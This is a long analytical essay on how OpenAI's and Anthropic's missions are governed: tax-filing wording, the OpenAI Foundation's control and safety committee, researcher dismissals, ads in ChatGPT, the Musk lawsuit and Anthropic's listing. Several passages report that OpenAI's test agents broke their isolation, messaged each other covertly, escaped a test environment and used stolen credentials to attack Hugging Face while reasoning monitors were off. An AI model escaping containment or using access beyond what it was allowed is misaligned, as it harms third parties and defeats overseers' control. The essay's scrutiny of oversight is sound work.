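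The departures on this list are weak evidence that OpenAI was pushing out safety staff in particular, because the company was replacing much of its leadership before its planned stock market listing. Its second-in-command, its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer left at about the same time. The chief revenue officer and the head of ethics had each been in the job for less than a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly attributed the changes to a new corporate focus, and an unnamed source told Axios that they were an overdue removal of weak leaders.

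### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The report said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

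The researchers answered in an open letter. Korbak also wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job. The researchers wrote that Balesni, who worked on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

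OpenAI denies this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not give more detail about what the researchers had done.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher may have permission to talk to an outside evaluator and still send it something that company rules forbid. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information about its models, particularly from people who might steal or misuse them. The dismissals came after METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so they could not have stopped that report, but they could still make employees more cautious during the next investigation.

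Judging the dispute would require knowing what the researchers shared, what the rules said about sharing it with METR, and how OpenAI treats other employees who break the same rules. Evidence that it usually gives salespeople a warning for comparable mistakes would make the researchers' account much more plausible, and evidence that it dismisses them would do the same for OpenAI's account.

Even a justified dismissal can affect the people who remain. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers fear a "chilling" effect on their colleagues. An employee who cannot tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might get her fired may have fewer of them. Clear written rules would reduce this effect because she could check in advance what she may share.

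### Do safety staff leave faster than other staff?

Lists of departures cannot show how turnover changes a mission, because they leave out how many people stayed. Axios names people who left OpenAI but gives no turnover rates. Journalists tend to cover a safety researcher's resignation more closely than an accountant's, so public lists will make safety staff look more likely to leave than they are.

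A fair comparison would be between the annual share of safety staff who leave and the share among employees of similar seniority in other technical jobs. Even then, a gap could be due to chance if the safety team is small. Suppose 12 of 60 safety researchers (20%) leave in a year, compared with 12% of other technical staff. If the safety researchers were really no more likely to leave than the others, 12 or more of them would still leave in about one year out of twenty. A similar gap three years in a row would be much less likely to occur by chance.

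The figures should also separate dismissals from resignations and show who replaced the people who left. A company could lose a fifth of its safety researchers every year and keep the same commitment to safety if it hired equally independent people in their place. If none leave, the reason could be that the company has stopped hiring people who raise objections.

The effect of turnover also depends on where people go. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, so their departure may have weakened OpenAI's attention to safety without reducing the industry's. Anthropic has since had a public resignation too, by the researcher who in September 2026 accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Comparable turnover figures from several developers would help show whether safety staff are leaving one company or the whole industry, and developers could publish them without revealing anything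 about their models.

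## Does vague mission language make drift easier?

Vague mission language probably makes drift easier to excuse and harder to detect, because employees who want to defend the mission can't easily tell what it rules out. An OpenAI researcher who objects to a new product and a colleague who wants to sell it can both appeal to the company's aim of benefiting all of humanity. But precise wording may not prevent drift, since OpenAI's tax filings continued to include an explicit promise about money for years after the company had started raising billions from investors.

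### How revenue settles the question

Researchers who study public agencies use the term "goal ambiguity" for how much room a goal leaves for interpretation. In a 2005 study of American federal agencies, Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey distinguished ambiguity in how to turn a mission into instructions, how to rank priorities and how to judge progress. Employees of agencies with more ambiguous goals tended to rate their agency's performance lower. But few agencies depend on sales, so the study can't show whether ambiguity leads to drift toward revenue.

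Vague mission language might make drift easier because different policies can fit the same words. In microfinance, "serving the poor" can mean lending to more people, lending to poorer people or charging less. Suppose a lender has 10,000 borrowers who owe $200 each, and ends the year with a surplus of $100,000. It could cut its interest rate by five percentage points, which would save each borrower $10 a year. It could make 500 more loans of $200. Or it could lend to people so poor that they can borrow only $50. If it lost $25 a year on each of these clients, the surplus would cover its losses on 4,000 of them for one year.

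The 500 new loans, the rate cut and the tiny loans would all serve the poor, so a mission that says only "serve the poor" gives managers no basis for choosing among them. The new loans are the best choice financially, because they will bring in interest next year, while the rate cut lowers income and the tiny loans use up the surplus. Managers who sincerely care about poverty may choose growth every year without noticing that they are choosing it for the revenue. A board that sees income every quarter but has no agreed measure of poverty may not notice either. Compartamos chose growth over cheaper loans for more than a decade, and could always describe this as serving the poor.

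### The case for broad wording

Some scholars think vagueness is useful. Eric Eisenberg, who studies communication in organizations, argued in 1984 that ambiguous statements let people who disagree about details work toward a common goal, and that they also make it easier for an organization to change course. BancoSol, a lender whose former social workers and former bankers fought constantly, might not have survived a vote on exactly how poor its clients should be. The statement "We serve small entrepreneurs" at least gave both groups a reason to stay.

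Precise missions can also become obsolete. The American charity March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, and once vaccines worked it had to find another purpose and chose birth defects. OpenAI's first mission statement included a wish to share its capabilities openly. If OpenAI had treated that as binding, it might by now have had to publish models that help people break into computer systems, which would conflict with its aim of benefiting humanity.

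Precise targets can be gamed too. If a lender promises never to lend more than $200 at a time, a loan officer who wants to lend $400 to a shopkeeper can lend $200 to her and $200 to her husband. Even an honest manager will tend to neglect whatever the targets leave out. CGAP's targets for Compartamos, for instance, left out the interest rate.

These are good arguments against reducing a mission to one number, but they don't justify a mission that outsiders can't check. A hybrid can keep a broad purpose, add a few specific prohibitions, and publicly explain any change to them. Its factions may find prohibitions harder to agree on than a slogan, but they will have to settle the disagreement eventually, and without a rule they may favor whichever side brings in more money.

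### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

American charities describe their mission in their annual tax returns. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) explains that this description has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit should keep its tax exemption. Willison compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024, which come in six versions. The table shows their main elements by the year each filing covers.

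| | 2016–2017 | 2018–2020 | 2021 | 2022–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance digital intelligence | Advance digital intelligence | Build general-purpose AI | Build general-purpose AI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
| Safety | Help the world build safe AI | Help the world build safe AI | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | The same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | None |
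| "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benefits spread as widely and evenly as possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plans and capabilities shared openly | Yes | No | No | No | No |

In 2020 OpenAI cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" in its mission statement, which probably changed little. The 2021 version made a significant change by shifting OpenAI's aim from helping the world build safe AI to building it. A small laboratory can help others by publishing its research, but it needs enormous amounts of capital to build the most advanced systems.

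The promise about financial return was the most specific part of the statement, and it lasted through the filing for 2023. By then OpenAI had run a for-profit subsidiary for four years, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it. The nonprofit itself received only $4,433 in contributions and grants in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, so donations were not paying for the models. OpenAI could truthfully reply that the nonprofit itself still owed nobody a return, but most of the work took place in a subsidiary whose investors expected one.

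This case is evidence against blaming drift mainly on vague language. The promise was clear enough for an outsider to see the conflict, but OpenAI still took the money, and the nonprofit kept its tax exemption. Clear wording can restrain an organization only if someone with power over it is willing to enforce that wording.

### The removal of "safely"

Sam Altman signed OpenAI's filing for 2024 on November 17, 2025, the month after the company's restructuring. In February 2026, Tufts professor Alnoor Ebrahim drew public attention to the filing's omission of "safely" and of the promise about financial return. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* presents his argument that, by dropping both, OpenAI explicitly signaled that it puts profits above the safety of its products. He adds that if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety,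 it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" was in every earlier filing, but Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added it only in the filing for 2022. Ebrahim's argument still holds, because all eight earlier filings contained the phrase "safe AI" and the latest statement does not mention safety.

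A better reply is that the new sentence predates the restructuring. OpenAI used almost the same words in its Charter, a statement of principles that also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the Charter as new on April 10, 2018, so the sentence is at least seven years older than the filing and also older than the profit-making subsidiary. Gioino quotes OpenAI's own explanation that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

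But OpenAI used to follow its mission with a commitment to safety. In the Charter, the sentence after the mission commits OpenAI to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI". In March 2019, OpenAI ended the mission sentence itself with a promise to do this "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing what came of it. The tax filing kept the mission but dropped that promise. The age of the wording doesn't explain that omission, or the loss of the promise about financial return.

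In the same filing, OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" and described a new committee to oversee safety and security. It would be odd for OpenAI to renounce safety in a filing that also stresses it, so Ebrahim probably reads too much intention into the deletion. His point about accountability is stronger, although the restructuring agreement imposed safety conditions that the mission statement doesn't mention. The deletion is a reason to check what OpenAI does about safety, but it doesn't show that OpenAI does less.

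The Charter also contained a much more specific promise. If another project that shared OpenAI's values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." According to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), Altman left this promise out of five new principles he published in April 2026. If so, the omission may matter more than the loss of "safely", because an outsider could at least say what events would have tested the promise.

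### Who decides whether Anthropic benefits humanity?

In its share prospectus, Anthropic defines its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) quotes incorporation papers from 2021 that referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later papers replaced with long-term benefit. The change makes the aim harder to check, because a company could justify almost any sale today by pointing to a benefit expected in thirty years, and nobody can yet show that the benefit has failed to arrive.

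Anthropic's directors decide whether the company is meeting this aim, though a trust elects most of them. Ebrahim writes that a public benefit corporation must report every year to its shareholders and the public. But Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, requires only a statement to shareholders at least every two years, and it lets the board choose the objectives and the standards for measuring them. A company's own charter or bylaws can add stricter requirements.

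In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish such a report every year and explain how it defines success, and the trust adds its own commentary. The report covers five goals, including "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" and "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". These are more specific than "long-term benefit", but no single company controls whether they are met. Anthropic could miss all five despite behaving very well, and other people's work could achieve some of them even if Anthropic behaved badly. Its president, Daniela Amodei, acknowledges in the foreword that the company directly controls only some of the outcomes.

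Her examples of progress are mostly good things that people have done with Claude. Defenders used it to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, and the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are real benefits, but they also help to sell Claude. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, which it says have both public benefit and "for-profit value". Such work can't show what Anthropic would do if public benefit and profit conflicted. A list of sales it had refused, with the revenue lost on each, would be more useful for that.

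Dario Amodei, the chief executive, offered something close to this in an October 2026 exchange with the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both men's lists of what the company had done over roughly the same year. Amodei's included strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's included $500 billion in computing deals and the loss of a commitment to slow down if Anthropic could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended that change as necessary flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier, which makes spending on computing part of the mission.

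Both men could appeal to "the long-term benefit of humanity", and that phrase gives no way to decide between them. Amodei's list is better evidence than the foreword's examples because he listed decisions that cost Anthropic money. But even a long list of sacrifices doesn't show that the company made the right sacrifices.

Outside experts doubt that the company can easily measure how much it benefits humanity. In Ortutay's Associated Press article that November, Sarah Kreps of Cornell said that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members really believe their work is good for humanity but might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley was more hopeful about a stock market listing. He expects outsiders to ask a public company more questions, and the company to answer partly to win investors' trust. That should produce more information, though investors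 may ask about safety mainly when it affects the share price.

Anthropic has made one commitment that is easy to measure. It pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Outsiders can check whether the fund receives the shares and where the money goes. But the percentage doesn't measure how responsibly Anthropic develops AI.

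### Would any of these missions forbid ads in ChatGPT?

OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT is a useful test because the company had been reluctant to run them. Altman once said he hated ads and called them a "last resort", according to Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to adults on its free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. People on the more expensive plans see none, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

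OpenAI justified the ads by citing its mission, arguing that they would pay for the computing that free users need and so give more people access. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said that AGI was meant to benefit everyone and not just "humanity who can pay," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). The current mission statement allows ads for this reason, but it would equally have allowed OpenAI to refuse them on the ground that people need an assistant with no reason to sell them things.

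The older statements would not have given much clearer guidance on advertising. "Safely" might exclude an ad that exploited someone in distress, but not advertising in general. The aim of spreading benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible could be used to argue for or against ads, since they help fund free access but only people who pay little or nothing have to look at them. Under Anthropic's wording, the choice would depend on what its directors consider responsible.

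Only the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" comes close to forbidding the ads, and whether it does depends on where the money goes. A museum can sell tickets to cover its costs without seeking a return, and ads that only funded the free tier might be acceptable for the same reason, though ads meant to raise profits for shareholders would not. But OpenAI sold ChatGPT subscriptions while this phrase was still in its filings, so its managers would probably have found a way to reconcile the phrase with advertising too.

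OpenAI's rules for ads are much stricter than any of its missions. It has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT* quotes a further promise never to sell users' data to advertisers. An outsider could test the first promise by asking the same thousand shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, on the same model, and comparing how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser's product. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* describes plans for new formats and "more native ways" for businesses to reach consumers, so the test would be worth repeating as the ads change.

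## Can a nonprofit parent keep a company on its mission?

OpenAI wrote its own rules for ads in ChatGPT and can rewrite them. It has less freedom to change the promises it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

Those promises give the Foundation strong legal powers over safety, and its safety committee has formally delayed models twice. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and the Foundation has no known staff for overseeing the company. The Foundation could probably stop OpenAI from releasing a model that the Foundation's directors knew was dangerous. It is much less certain that the directors would find out in time, or that they would block a profitable plan they had already approved as company directors.

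### Three kinds of control

People who argue about whether a nonprofit controls a company may be talking about its shares, its right to appoint directors, or its ability to stop managers in practice. A nonprofit can have one of these without the others. If a charity owns 90% of a bakery in shares without votes, it gets most of any dividend but has no say in how the bakery is run. If it owns only 10%, but in special shares that let it choose all the directors, it gets a tenth of any dividend and decides who governs the bakery. Even then, if those directors meet four times a year and see only the figures the manager brings them, the manager may still decide whether the bakery goes on hiring homeless people.

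The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who drew attention to OpenAI's deletion of "safely", concludes from this share that the nonprofit board has in effect "given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company." But he also notes that the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board, which a shareholder with 26% of the votes could not normally do.

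OpenAI's earlier structure shows why his arithmetic fails. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares that structure with the one OpenAI proposed in December 2024 and the one it finally adopted. The statement is by Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had protested against the original plan.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value soars |
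| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |

The nonprofit's control shrank in the restructuring, even though its stake rose from about 2% to 26%. Before, the mission came ahead of profit in every decision. Now directors can weigh shareholders' returns when they decide how many ads to show or which laws to lobby against, unless the decision concerns safety or security.

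The nonprofit also lost its special authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", though it considers the outcome much better than the original proposal. Ebrahim is right that the nonprofit gave up a lot of control, but a percentage describes the loss poorly.

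### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors comes from a special class of shares, called Class N. The agreement with California's attorney general (California Department of Justice, 2025) gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint them for as long as it holds these shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors.

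The agreement also gives the Foundation the power to remove directors, but it doesn't call this power "sole". According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve-month period by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but a director who annoyed investors might still lose her seat.

The size of the Foundation's stake matters here. If it voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor, which would be hard to arrange. The Foundation keeps its right to appoint directors when OpenAI sells new shares, but its percentage falls each time unless it buys some too. By May 2026 its stake was worth roughly $200 billion in a company valued at about $852 billion, or around 23%.

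The Foundation could also give its powers away. Under the agreement, its board decides whether to surrender the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in the rights of those shares. The attorney general has no automatic veto, but the notice gives him time to go to court. The arrangement therefore protects the Foundation well against outsiders, but less well against its own directors.

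### Authority over safety

On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion in its first three months, but its testers want to delay the release by three months to check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's directors would have to decide without considering the $2 billion, which the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh against the risk.

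Directors who are barred from considering revenue may still count the benefits of an early release to patients, students and programmers, since the mission is to benefit humanity. A director who wants the revenue can therefore usually find a reason based on the mission to approve the release. The rule should still have some effect, because people who have to justify a release without mentioning money may notice when their other reasons are weak.

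The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Delaware's conditions are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also describes OpenAI's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. This partly answers Ebrahim's worry about holding the boards accountable for safety, since Delaware's attorney general is one of the people entitled to do so.

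The extent of the committee's authority is unclear. California's agreement entitles it to "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, under a separate contract between the company and the Foundation. OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, a deal with the Pentagon counts as a safety decision.

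The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this as encouraging, but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. That could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the delays did little harm to the business. If managers accepted a delay that let a competitor release first, that would be better evidence that they respect the committee.

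The committee's limited power may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. When the nonprofit's board tried dismissal in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, but few employees would resign over a three-week delay to a release.

### The same people on both boards

Most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company, so they have to supervise decisions they take part in. Their duty at the Foundation is to the mission, but at the company they must usually balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The agreement requires them to attend yearly training on the difference between the two roles. Ebrahim finds it hard to see how they could oversee themselves.

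Some overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's is useful, because a director who attends the company's meetings learns about its plans early. An entirely separate board might hear about a model only when it is ready to launch. But when the two boards have almost all the same members, having both vote adds little.

OpenAI had a year to appoint at least one more director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it instead appointed two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both the Foundation's board and the company's. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointment to a possible stock market listing. Not For Private Gain objects that their companies are prominent customers of OpenAI.

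In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment, made about six weeks before the deadline, as the bare minimum. But it did meet the requirement, and Christiano was not an obvious choice for a company that wanted a committee that raised few objections. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of the risk of losing control of AI that neither the industry nor OpenAI was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level." His nine colleagues on the full board can outvote him, but he can ask the safety committee better questions.

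A majority of the company's directors must be independent, which under the agreement means they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets this standard. Bret Taylor chairs both boards and also runs Sierra, a company that *OpenAI Report Card* lists among OpenAI's business partners. This does not show that he or anyone else has put private interests first, but having someone outside the board judge its directors' independence would be more reassuring.

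The Foundation's wealth also gives it a conflict of interest. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A safety delay that cut the value of these holdings by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion on paper, roughly 40 times the $41 million in grants it awarded that year. It also has the right to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain fears will make it favor speed. Its directors should ignore losses to the Foundation in safety decisions because it is a stockholder, but they may find that difficult. The charity that owned 39.2% of Compartamos likewise gained from the high interest rates it might have opposed.

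### The Hugging Face incident

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal and Kolter's testimony count against a claim that broad. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests in July 2026, which suggests that the Foundation's oversight can fail when it matters.

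*Not For Private Gain* reconstructs the weeks before the attack from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's security responders connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. The systems that monitor models' written reasoning had not been running on those tests.

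The committee's power to halt a release was of little use here, because the models did the damage before OpenAI had released them. But its authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could have insisted on monitoring, or on a pause after the server crashed, if it knew what was happening. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee. If it knew about the warning signs and let the tests continue, its judgment was poor. If nobody told it, it relied too heavily on managers who had not grasped the problem themselves.

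Having its own staff would help the Foundation oversee the company. Its committee consists of part-time directors, and as of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization," although the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's models.

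The Foundation can't easily blame the company for a lack of staff. The California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. A few engineers who reported to the committee and could inspect test logs themselves would cost OpenAI very little. If the Foundation still has none, it's probably because its directors haven't asked for them.

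### Health Net and The Philadelphia Inquirer

Ebrahim argues that other structures would have served the public better, and gives two examples. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate health foundation. Ebrahim says this gave the foundation majority control, though an 80% stake would do so only if the shares carried ordinary votes. The second example is the Philadelphia Inquirer, a newspaper that became a public benefit corporation in 2016 and belongs to the nonprofit Lenfest Institute.

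Health Net's conversion put most of the company's value into a charity, which could spend it on health whatever the insurer did next, whereas the Inquirer's owner is there to keep the newspaper itself committed to local journalism. An 80% stake in OpenAI would have given the Foundation about three times as much money as it received. Without the right to appoint directors or block a release, though, the Foundation might have had less influence over safety than it has now.

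Ebrahim says that the Inquirer can attract investment without compromising its purpose, but he gives no evidence of how either the Inquirer or Health Net behaved after changing its structure. To judge the Health Net conversion, we would want to know whether the insurer refused more claims than its nonprofit rivals. For the Inquirer, the most useful evidence would be a case in which the institute overruled managers who wanted to cut reporting to save money. Without such evidence, the two cases show only that other structures are possible.

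A coalition of California nonprofits wanted the attorney general to make OpenAI transfer all its assets to an independent charity. The charity's directors would not have had to supervise themselves, but they would have known less about the technology. If their only role was to hold shares and make grants, they would also have had no reason to ask how OpenAI tested its models. An independent board with the present committee's powers and its own technical staff would probably work better than either the proposed charity or the current arrangement.

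### Who can take a charity to court?

Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company for neglecting its interests, but a charity has no shareholders. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) ask who then makes sure that a nonprofit's managers pursue its mission. They suggest that a shared purpose can help by guiding managers and motivating staff. But this is of little use when people inside and outside the organization disagree about what its purpose requires.

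The state's attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity." California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Members of the public who think the Foundation has neglected its mission usually have to persuade one of these officials to act.

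Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to the OpenAI nonprofit in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its purpose. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI could use them only for the purpose he and the founders had agreed on. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching that trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company.

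After a three-week trial in May 2026, a nine-member jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The court did not decide whether OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust, although Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes them as "cleared". It also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

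Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, though it is unclear whether he has. The judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

The time limit for suing was three years, which can make gradual drift hard to challenge. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but Musk said he recognized the breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. A donor has little evidence at the first small change, but by the time the pattern is obvious, it may be too late to sue. Even if the case had been timely, the trial might have revealed little about safety, because the judge repeatedly excluded evidence on that subject.

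The 2025 agreement gives California's attorney general oversight powers that do not depend on an old donation. The attorney general can meet members of a Foundation committee twice a year and senior company managers every quarter, hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes, and take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general now oversee fewer of OpenAI's decisions, because the nonprofit controls fewer of them, but may oversee them more actively.

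State attorneys general may also want to keep a company in their state, which gives them a reason not to press it too hard. California's agreement with OpenAI opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and the company's contribution to the state's economy. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside its concessions on safety and charitable assets.

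Bonta has nevertheless confronted OpenAI. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that he demanded information about the Hugging Face attack and the wider security risks of OpenAI's models. On November 16, 2026, he sued the company. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames a lack of safeguards.

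An attorney general could make these allegations against any company, whoever owned it. To bring a case about the nonprofit's control, an attorney general would have to find out what the safety committee knew in May and June, how it responded, and whether OpenAI's directors considered anything besides the mission when the tests resumed on July 7. The attorneys general have the authority to investigate this, and the committee's records would be a good place to start.

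## What protects Anthropic's mission now that its shares are publicly traded?

Two small groups control Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the directors, and the company's seven founders hold a bare majority of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide. The people who bought shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026 can't outvote either group.

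This protects the mission well against outside shareholders, but much less well against the founders and employees, who can together overrule the trust and own a great deal of Anthropic stock. Investors may also gain influence without votes, because Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. The company had already dropped its most demanding safety promise nine months before the listing.

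### The listing and the spending behind it

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83 each, began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock market listing, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that investors bought about 980 million shares, roughly 6% of the company.

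Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although its operating loss was only $1.26 billion. Most of the difference was an accounting charge on notes that convert into Anthropic shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, which counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes about $80 billion of losses to this effect and points out that cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

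The spending commitments are a better reason for concern. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the prospectus disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Fortune reported in November that an updated filing showed about $895 billion in future spending of all kinds. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, about the same ratio as OpenAI's.

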